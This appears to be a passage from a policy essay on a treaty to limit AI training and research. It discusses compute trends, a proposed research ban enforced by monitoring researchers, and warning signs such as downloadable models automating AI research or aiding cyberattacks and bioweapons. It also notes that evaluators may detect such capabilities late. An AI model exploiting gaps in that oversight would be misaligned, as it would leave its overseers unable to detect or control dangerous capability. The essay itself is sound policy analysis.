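According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms add a threefold gain, for a combined gain of about fifteenfold a year. A cap on training would stop the fivefold growth but not the gain from algorithms, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

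Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues also fear a quite different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, which no limit on computation would cover.

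By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research a ban would forbid. Governments would monitor them through interviews and intelligence work, and would protect whistleblowers. A list of approved training methods would also help, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that the current course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't will think it weighs a definite loss of freedom against a speculative danger.

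American free-speech law is another obstacle to a ban. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but calls for free-speech protections in any licensing system either way. A ban on research would be harder to defend than a licence for weights, because it would stop people from sharing ideas.

Interviews and whistleblowers also have a practical weakness. They work when research needs teams of people, but if one person can run a few hundred artificial researchers, there is almost nobody to interview. Tadepalli's proposal to limit the computing power used for research doesn't depend on anyone talking and would intrude less on what people say and write, but it would miss work on the scale of TasteVal.

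### Signs that the baseline is too high

The clearest sign that a ban on training might no longer be enough would be a downloadable model that matched the best human experts at AI research with no score to guide it. Evaluators could test each new open-weight release on the version of TasteVal that hides the score. A multiplier above 1 would mean that anyone with a few servers could run a team of capable AI researchers. If such a model also found a new training method that others confirmed, the case for a ban that covered only training would be very weak.

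The decline in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability is easier to track. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, somebody should be able to do so with 10²³ FLOP around the middle of 2028 and with 10²² around the middle of 2030. If somebody does so much earlier, the limits are weakening faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. The FLOP count has to include the training of any model whose answers the new one learned from, or distillation will look like progress in algorithms.

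Evaluators could also repeat METR's study at a company that uses only open-weight models. If its progress doubled while its computing power and staff stayed the same, the released models would be doing a large share of the research. It would also be a warning if a released model broke into well-defended networks unaided, or gave untrained people real help in making a biological weapon. Either would be a reason for controls on running models, whether or not AI research had sped up.

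Observers may notice these signs late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR did not publish this view until November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Negotiators should therefore watch the closed models. If one of them passes these tests during the talks, a downloadable model may well pass them within a year, and the treaty will need limits on running models before then.
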